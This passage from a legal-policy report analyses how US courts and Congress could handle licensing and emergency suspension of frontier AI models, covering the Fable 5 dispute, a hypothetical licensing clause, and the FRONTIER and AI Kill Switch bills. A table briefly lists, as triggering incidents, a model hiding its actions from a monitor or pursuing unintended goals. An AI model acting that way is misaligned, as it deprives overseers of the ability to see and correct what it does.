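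The two sides use different meanings of "licence". In law, a licence requirement makes it an offence to act without permission, and the framework is not known to do that. In practice, a developer that ignores the government's advice risks an export-control letter. Legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may be "closer to de facto mandatory" for this reason. The think tank describes the practical pressure on developers better than the government does, but the government's description is the one that matters under *Bennett*, and it protects the arrangement from review. If Commerce punished a developer for refusing to take part, the developer would have something definite to challenge, though ECRA might again rule out an ordinary lawsuit.

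### The Protect Democracy records suit

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says that courts "cannot review action they cannot identify". On August 7 the group used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the framework, its participants and its legal basis, and on September 1 it sued. Standing is easy to establish in such a case because anyone can request records under the Act and a refusal counts as an injury, so the group did not have to show that the framework had harmed it.

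On October 30 the government withheld all 30 relevant records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated July 31 called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order dated May 24, which the government identified as the record on the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are notices to AI labs about which partners the government has cleared for early access to a covered model.

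The government invoked exemptions for national security, confidential business information and legal advice, among others. The national-security exemption is hard to reconcile with a White House official's comment in August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials can sometimes classify a document after someone has asked for it, but they must follow special procedures. The description of the 28 records also partly supports the critics, since the word "cleared" suggests that a partner needs the government's approval.

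The court had not ruled on the exemptions by November 6. In September, an advocacy coalition had also asked for the rules to be published. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that sharing them only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. A small lab might also learn from reading the rules that it has grounds to sue.

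### Remedies

If a plaintiff meets the entry conditions, the judge can choose among several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on the sample rule | When a judge grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under section 705 of the APA | Postpones the rule during the lawsuit | Usually on the same test as a preliminary injunction |
| Preliminary injunction | Bars officials from enforcing the rule during the lawsuit | The plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and fairness and the public interest favour it |
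| Vacatur | Wipes out the rule | The judge has found the rule unlawful |
| Remand without vacatur | Leaves the rule in force while the agency corrects its mistake | The mistake looks fixable and removing the rule would be disruptive |

Under remand without vacatur, a developer could win its case and still have to follow the rule. If the agency had not explained its 10^26 threshold but had good evidence that large models are dangerous, the judge might leave the licence requirement in place while the agency wrote a better explanation.

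To get temporary relief, a plaintiff has to show harm that a later victory would not repair. Lost income often fails this test. In *Wisconsin Gas v. FERC* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that a recoverable financial loss counts as irreparable only if it threatens the existence of the business. Legion's complaint calls its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", which closely fits that standard. Legion could also argue that it would never recover its losses from the government, but judges differ on how much weight that argument deserves.

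In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which protect people who are not part of the lawsuit. An injunction may go only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Court left open whether the APA lets judges vacate a rule for everyone, and it did not rule out class actions.

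That open question matters to competing developers. Vacatur would lift the sample rule for all of them at once, but if one developer won an injunction, it could train its next model while the agency kept enforcing the rule against its rivals. Those rivals would then have a strong reason to sue as well.

The justices have disagreed about whether courts can vacate a rule, which voids it for everyone. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Barrett, doubted that the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful action authorizes this. Kavanaugh defended vacatur in *Corner Post* (2024), where a truck stop challenged a rule on debit-card fees. He pointed out that an order not to enforce the rule against the truck stop would have achieved nothing, because the rule applied to banks. Customers of AI companies are in the same position when a rule applies only to the companies.

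Legion might have needed a narrower order. Vacatur is an APA remedy, so it was probably unavailable. If the judge could only grant an injunction, *CASA* would have limited it to what Legion needed, perhaps an order letting Anthropic serve Legion's staff. Anthropic could have checked the nationality of one customer's employees, but Fable 5 would have stayed off for everyone else.

The government can also ask a higher court to suspend a ruling while it appeals. In *Trump v. California*, the Supreme Court treated interference with the executive branch's internal work as irreparable harm to the government. A developer could argue that a ban on its own product is not an internal matter, but the ruling in its favor might be suspended while judges considered that argument.

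### Why a short pause can decide the matter

Even a fast lawsuit is slow compared with the life of a frontier model.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, up to the reported go-ahead | 12 days |
| June export order, from issue to full withdrawal | 18 days |
| Anthropic's suit over its first supply-chain designation, up to a preliminary injunction | About three weeks or less |
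| Longest government access before release to other partners, under the June 2 order | 30 days |
| Protect Democracy's records suit, with no ruling by November 6 | 66 days |
| Fable 5, from release to its successor | About three months |
| Anthropic's suit over its first designation, up to a final ruling by the trial judge | 171 days |

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, about a fifth of its time as Anthropic's newest general model. If the order had lasted until a final ruling, and that ruling had taken as long as the one on the first designation, a successor would have replaced the model before the judge decided. Legion similarly said that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". This time pressure gives a developer a strong reason to accept the government's terms, even if it expects to win in court.

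Delay can also be useful. If the danger from Fable 5 was real, the few weeks officials wanted for hardening government systems could have prevented most of the harm, and a judge who lifted the order could not undo attacks made with the model. A judge might also find a few weeks of lost sales minor compared with that risk.

Only a temporary restraining order would reliably have come in time. A judge can grant one within hours, normally for up to 14 days. But the judge would have had to reject a national-security claim with little evidence beyond Lutnick's unexplained letter and Anthropic's account of a jailbreak that the public had not seen.

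## What Congress could write into a new statute

The sample rule's biggest legal problem is that no statute authorizes it, which Congress could fix with a short statute. A new act could also settle questions that a judge would otherwise have to decide, such as who may sue and how long an emergency order lasts. The act and any rule under it would still have to comply with the Constitution, and the agency would still have to justify how it used its new power.

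| Hurdle | What Congress can do about it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No statutory authority | Name the activities that need permission | Disputes over words the act leaves unclear |
| Major questions doctrine | Authorize the licence expressly | Little, unless the agency stretches the act to cover something new |
| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | Write the threshold and the grounds for refusal into the act | Review of every choice the agency makes itself |
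| Notice and comment | Allow interim rules or a shorter procedure | Due process for a developer that an order singles out |
| Access to court | Choose the court, the deadline and the standard of review | Standing and most constitutional claims |
| Constitutional limits | Nothing | Nondelegation, presidential control of officials, jury trials and free speech |

A choice Congress makes itself is safer in court than one it leaves to an agency, because courts cannot use the APA to strike down a statute for being badly reasoned.

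### A clause that would authorize the sample rule

Clause C, which is imaginary like clauses A and B, covers both halves of the sample rule.

> Clause C
>
> (a) The Secretary of Commerce shall by rule prohibit any person from training a covered model without a license from the Secretary, or releasing one before it passes a safety test that the Secretary prescribes.
>
> (b) A covered model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counted as the Secretary provides by rule. The Secretary shall review that number every year and may by rule raise or lower it, or add models that perform as well as covered models, so that this section covers the models that pose a catastrophic risk.
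>
> (c) The Secretary may refuse a license or block a release only on a written finding that the training or release would pose a catastrophic risk that no lesser condition would adequately reduce. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The Secretary shall decide each application within 60 days.
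>
> (d) If the Secretary finds that a catastrophic risk is imminent, the Secretary may immediately suspend the training, release or internal use of a covered model for up to 30 days, and may renew the suspension once on a new written finding.
>
> (e) Any person injured by a decision under this section may petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The court shall expedite the case and may suspend the decision in the meantime. Only a federal district court may impose a fine.

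Paragraph (a) expressly gives the Secretary the power to license. It names both training and release, so the Secretary would not have to argue, as under clause B, that a power over one includes the other. It should also satisfy the major questions doctrine, even in Justice Gorsuch's strict version. Because the paragraph says "shall", a Secretary who disliked the policy could not lawfully decline to write the rule, and someone with standing could ask a court to order the Secretary to act.

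Paragraph (b) sets a number in the statute and grants a power to change it. It also lets the Secretary decide how to count operations, a question that a judge would otherwise settle under *Loper Bright*.

The findings in paragraph (c) give a court something definite to check. They also put the burden of proof on the government, which may matter more than the threshold. The Secretary would have to show that a model nobody has trained yet poses a catastrophic risk, and would often lack the evidence. Congress could instead make the developer prove that its model is safe, as a drug company must before it sells a new medicine. But there is no agreed method for proving that a frontier model is safe, so that requirement could amount to a ban.

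The 60-day deadline reflects how quickly developers replace their models. Clause C does not specify what happens if the Secretary misses the deadline, so a developer would have to sue for a decision. Congress could avoid such suits by treating a missed deadline as approval, though an understaffed agency would then approve models it had never examined.

Paragraph (d) limits a suspension to 60 days, including the renewal. A suspension of one model is an order, so the Secretary could impose it without notice and comment. Due process would still apply, so a careful drafter would add a prompt hearing.

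Judicial review under paragraph (e) would have changed the dispute over Anthropic's models in June. ECRA exempts export controls from ordinary APA review, while clause C keeps that review and lets a court pause an order quickly. It also lets injured customers sue, so a company like Legion LegalTech could challenge a suspension even if the developer preferred to negotiate.

### How much power Congress may hand over

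A developer could still argue that clause C gives the Secretary power that belongs to Congress. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has found that a delegation to the executive branch failed this test only twice, both times in 1935, in cases about New Deal controls on oil and industry.

The most recent major challenge failed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount but set no maximum, and the charge for early 2022 was 25.2% of the revenue it covered. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the scheme unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3.

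Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear both the policy the FCC must pursue and the limits of its power. She held that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the FCC may not collect more than the programmes need. The statute also names the beneficiaries and limits the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and widely used.

Kagan's reasoning helps drafters of an AI law, because the telephone statute describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the FCC must update as technology advances. She accepted this because the criteria stay the same while the list of services changes. Clause C similarly lets the Secretary move the threshold, but only to cover models that meet a fixed definition of catastrophic risk.

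Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, and the power to license frontier training is large. All three main opinions in the case emphasize this proportionality and the statute's context, according to a post on Notice & Comment. A clause that let the Secretary license AI "in the public interest", with no further detail, would therefore be riskier than clause C, although the Court has upheld similar phrases.

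Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He regarded the telephone charge as a tax. According to the majority, he would require Congress to set a tax rate or perhaps a cap. That rule would not affect a licence, but developers might use it to challenge the fees that pay for licensing. Gorsuch distinguishes taxes from fees that give the payer a benefit. Congress could avoid the argument by writing a maximum fee into the act.

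Justice Gorsuch set out his broader test in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), a case about registering sex offenders. Under this test, Congress must make the policy choices itself, but it may leave details to an agency or make a rule depend on facts that an agency finds. Clause C mostly meets this standard because Congress decides that training needs a licence and how large a disaster counts. Gorsuch might object to the words "adequately reduce" because they let the Secretary decide how much risk the public should accept.

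He would probably object more strongly to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from which clause C takes a simplified definition of catastrophic risk. The bill calls a developer's precautions acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it does not explain how to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths.

Only two other justices joined Gorsuch's dissent, so clause C would probably survive. Justice Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, wrote that the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron deference have already eased many of the concerns about broad delegations. He also thinks the nondelegation doctrine has even less force in national security, which the government would surely invoke for an AI law.

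A related doctrine limits delegation to private bodies. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, private groups licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures. In the telephone case, the Court let a private company calculate the charges because the FCC had the final say. The bill's verifiers should pass the same test, since they recommend changes and refer dangers to the Secretary but cannot block a model. If Congress made a verifier's approval a condition of release, it would need to let the department overrule the verifier.

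### Fixed and adjustable definitions

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that Congress could write a general definition into the statute and let an agency add a detailed one. Executive Order 14110 similarly described the dangerous abilities that concerned President Biden and directed the Commerce Department to choose the technical conditions. California's SB 1047 was more rigid. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations but not the $100 million cost threshold.

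Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, and would have to consider every two years whether an increase is warranted. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of more efficient training methods.

These instructions can conflict. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to match today's 10^26-operation models while staying under the threshold, and the Under Secretary would have no power to cover the new models. The one-way rule protects small companies from an agency that wants to regulate more of the industry, but the gains in efficiency suggest that danger won't come only from the largest models.

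The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, sets its threshold in dollars instead of computing operations. It covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As chips improve, the same money buys more computing, so the number of operations needed to reach the threshold would rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If cloud prices followed Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar rises 49% a year, $100 million would buy about 3.3 times as many operations after three years.

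The bill corrects for this by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security, who may broaden or narrow the definitions, to update them every year. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the models' abilities, national security and any other factor "the Secretary determines relevant". That last phrase exposes the bill to a nondelegation challenge. Kagan accepted a similar phrase in the telephone statute because any added principle had to be consistent with the rest of the act.

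The timetable would be harder to defend. The first update would be due 90 days after the bill became law, although a major rule usually takes more than a year. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for its main rules and expressly requires notice and comment. Courts do not usually treat a tight statutory deadline as good cause to skip that procedure, so Congress should authorize interim rules if it wants these dates met.

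The FRONTIER Act also leaves many details to the courts. For example, it doesn't specify whether the computing a developer uses to generate training data counts towards the threshold. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", and that power doesn't clearly extend to settling this question.

### The bills before Congress

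Members of both parties introduced these two bills on July 23, 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic restored Fable 5. Neither bill would create a licence for training.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency | Department of Commerce |
| Trigger for an order | A "covered incident" has occurred, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor or causing ten deaths | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
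| Power | Make a company cut off users, stop running a model or shut it down | Suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use |
| Standard | The response must be proportionate to the incident | A written finding with facts and reasons, though a preliminary determination is enough at first |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Review | Reconsideration within five days; petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Hearing in the department; then the federal trial court in Washington, under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard |
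| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $20 million a day, imposed by the department | $10 million a day, imposed by a court |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced, not enacted | Introduced, not enacted |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power to slow or shut down systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. The government could not use this power to stop a launch based on alarming test results.

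The list of incidents is broad, however, and includes any case outside structured testing in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A developer could argue that Congress meant something more serious than an AI office assistant deleting the wrong files, but the definition sets no minimum harm for this kind of incident. The main protection against a shutdown over something trivial is the requirement that the response be proportionate.

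The AI Kill Switch Act also applies only to companies that offer a system to others through an online service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would not cover a new company preparing its first model, and it probably would not cover a company that only publishes weights for download. Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, points out that a power to switch models off works fully only on models a company hosts itself. She would therefore have any tests of open-weight models done before publication, as the sample rule does.

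The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the sample rule. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill requires registration rather than licensing, because it gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a complete statement on safety grounds. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for companies of this size.

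The bill's emergency power is much stronger. It covers, among other dangers, help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". The bill makes an exception for information that is already public, but only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". In the Fable 5 dispute, it would therefore not have been enough for Anthropic to point out that older models and a Chinese rival found the same vulnerabilities.

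Maldonado, by contrast, thinks the government should have to show that a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign models before it restricts an American company's closed model that has it. Otherwise, users may move to models that American officials cannot switch off. This requirement is sensible when a free model performs as well. If applied too strictly, it would let each developer defend its model by pointing to another developer's, even if the government could stop them all.

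Under the bill, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, unless it claimed that the emergency section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The June restriction lasted 18 days, and a provisional order that short would end before a judge could review it. With one final order, a suspension could last 135 days, longer than the roughly three months between Fable 5 and its successor.

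In return, the developer would get protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Secretary would have to provide the evidence, hold a hearing within 30 days of a request and prove that the order is justified. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. If the case reached court, the judge would have to set a schedule within ten days.

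The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency section the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This would prevent officials from citing such a risk to repeat the June order. But they could still use export controls against a smaller danger, or against one outside the definition, such as espionage. The government would then face stricter limits when acting against the worst risks than against lesser ones. Congress could fix this by applying the same procedure to any security-based restriction on a frontier model.

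Both sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had released a longer, 269-page discussion draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to Your AI Reference (2026), the draft offers developers a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development in exchange for mandatory federal audits of the largest companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that it also covers subjects such as workforce training and international standards. A discussion draft has no legal status, but the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the FRONTIER Act turned one part of it into a bill.

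That bill replaces the general freeze with a narrower ban on new state requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is the closest to the part of the sample rule that covers release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Warner's bill would also make government review mandatory.

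The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed expire then. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

### A dedicated AI agency

Some proposals would give frontier AI its own regulator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and have the power to revoke those licences. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent licensing body later that year. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, which would have examined frontier models for dangers such as assisting with biological weapons and cyberattacks.

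The main arguments for a dedicated agency are skill and speed. A few dozen specialists who test every new model would learn more than officials who encounter one occasionally, and would keep a record of how earlier models behaved. A single agency could also give developers one set of requirements, whereas in 2026 the Commerce Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the White House all influenced which models companies could offer, and to whom.

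At the 2023 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery objected that regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new agency would delay action. Others worry that established companies would shape the licence conditions to keep out smaller rivals. Altman ran one of the companies that could most easily afford a licence, so this worry is reasonable, but it does not prove that his proposal was wrong. An AI agency would also depend on a few companies for much of its information and many of its recruits.

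The FRONTIER Act is a compromise that would put a new Under Secretary inside an existing department and have private organizations do most of the checking. The Center for American Progress is more concerned with limits on the President than with which agency acts. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models only with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

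Congress would find it difficult to override a restriction. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote, so Congress must pass a new law, which the President can veto. A restriction that expires unless Congress extends it would give lawmakers more control, because the President would need their votes to continue it.

### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

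Supporters of a dedicated agency have often wanted to protect it from political pressure. For about ninety years, Congress could do so by creating a commission whose members the President could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that option for most regulators on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 for President Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. He had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his priorities.

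Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. He relied on the first Congress, which accepted this view in 1789, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld the dismissal of a postmaster. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) had made an exception for the FTC, reasoning that it did not exercise executive power. Roberts answered that the FTC now writes binding rules, sues companies and enforces about 80 statutes, and he overruled whatever remained of the exception.

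Supporters of the result say voters should know whom to blame for a regulator's mistakes. Kavanaugh made this argument in the telephone case, writing that no elected official answers for what an independent agency does. Roberts added that officials free of the President often become more dependent on Congress. For AI, another reason to want the President in charge is that shutting down a widely used model could affect the economy, the armed forces and relations with allies.

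Justice Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention the removal of officials and that its drafters never debated it. Congress had created independent commissions since 1887. She also criticized the majority for leaving the Federal Reserve out of its ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld removal protections for the Fed's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. The ABA Journal quotes her as writing, "Chaos will follow".

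The dissenters' worry applies to an AI regulator, whose decisions could be worth billions of dollars to one company and its rivals. A president who can dismiss the regulator's head can press for a favourable decision. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so the danger is real. But neither bill from July would create an independent regulator. Both give their emergency powers to cabinet secretaries, whom the President could already dismiss at will, so *Slaughter* would not change who controls those powers.

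Congress can still make it harder for a president to interfere with a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate approval for appointments, a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority vote. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act, and no more than three members could belong to one party, a president could not win a vote merely by dismissing opponents, because dismissing them would leave the commission unable to act.

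The effect of such a deadlock depends on what the law forbids. Under clause C, nobody could train a covered model without a licence, so a commission that could not vote would stop all new frontier training, whereas under a law that only allowed emergency orders, it could stop nothing. A supermajority rule is also poorly suited to emergencies, when a few days may matter. Written findings, time limits and quick access to a court are more practical protections, because they work even if the official in charge wants to please the President.

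Congress could also include a fallback, such as a clause that shrinks an AI commission's powers if a court strikes down its members' protection from dismissal. It would have to do this in the original act because, as Gorsuch observed in his *Slaughter* concurrence, a president would probably veto a later bill that took power away from his own officials.

### Who may impose fines

Congress also has less freedom than it once did to let a regulator fine companies on its own. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Seventh Amendment entitles a defendant to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. The amendment protects jury trials in cases like those that English common-law courts heard when the country was founded. The SEC's case qualified because it alleged fraud and the $300,000 penalty was meant to punish.

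The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let a workplace safety agency impose fines without a jury because Congress had created new duties unknown to the common law. A duty to keep a working off switch for an AI model looks similarly new. But a developer would answer that a fine for running a dangerous product resembles a common-law negligence suit, and the Court read the exception narrowly in *Jarkesy*.

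In 2024 the FCC fined the largest mobile phone companies for selling customers' location data. The FCC issues a fine after reviewing written submissions, but a company can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue, which gives it a new trial before a jury. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out AT&T's $57 million fine, reasoning that a trial held after the agency has found a company liable comes too late. The Second Circuit upheld Verizon's fine because the company could have had a jury trial if it had not paid. The Supreme Court took up both cases in 2026.

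The FCC's defence would not help the AI Kill Switch Act much. The Department of Homeland Security would impose the fines itself after offering a hearing, and the bill does not guarantee a new jury trial before the company has to pay. At $20 million a day, a month of disobedience could cost $600 million. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that sends all fines to a district court, like the one at the end of clause C.

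The FRONTIER Act already requires the Attorney General or, for some violations, a state attorney general to sue for civil penalties. But a developer sued for disobeying a final emergency order could not argue in that case that the order was unlawful, and would have to challenge the order separately. A developer that did not do so in time could therefore face a very large penalty for disobeying an order that no court had reviewed. The Supreme Court indicated in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that Congress may limit challenges in this way if it does so expressly.

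*Jarkesy* concerns penalties, so it should not stop an agency from refusing a licence or ordering a developer to suspend a model. Those powers would deter most frontier developers more than a fine would.

### Free speech and licensing

A developer could also claim that requiring a licence to release a model violates the First Amendment, because code and a model's answers are forms of expression and the government may rarely require permission to speak. Its best precedent would be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing system that lacked a quick route to court and made the exhibitor prove that a film deserved a licence. The government would reply that it licenses many products and activities that involve information, and that a safety test measures what a model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the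 Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the video app affected speech but unanimously upheld it on national security grounds. Under that approach, a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would have a good chance of surviving, but a test for political bias would probably fail. The training half of the rule is easier to defend because a developer that is still training a model has not yet published anything. Congress could strengthen the release half by setting clear standards, short deadlines and prompt court review, and by making the government prove the danger. Clause C does all of this, but the FRONTIER Act delays court review of provisional orders, which would give a developer a serious objection.
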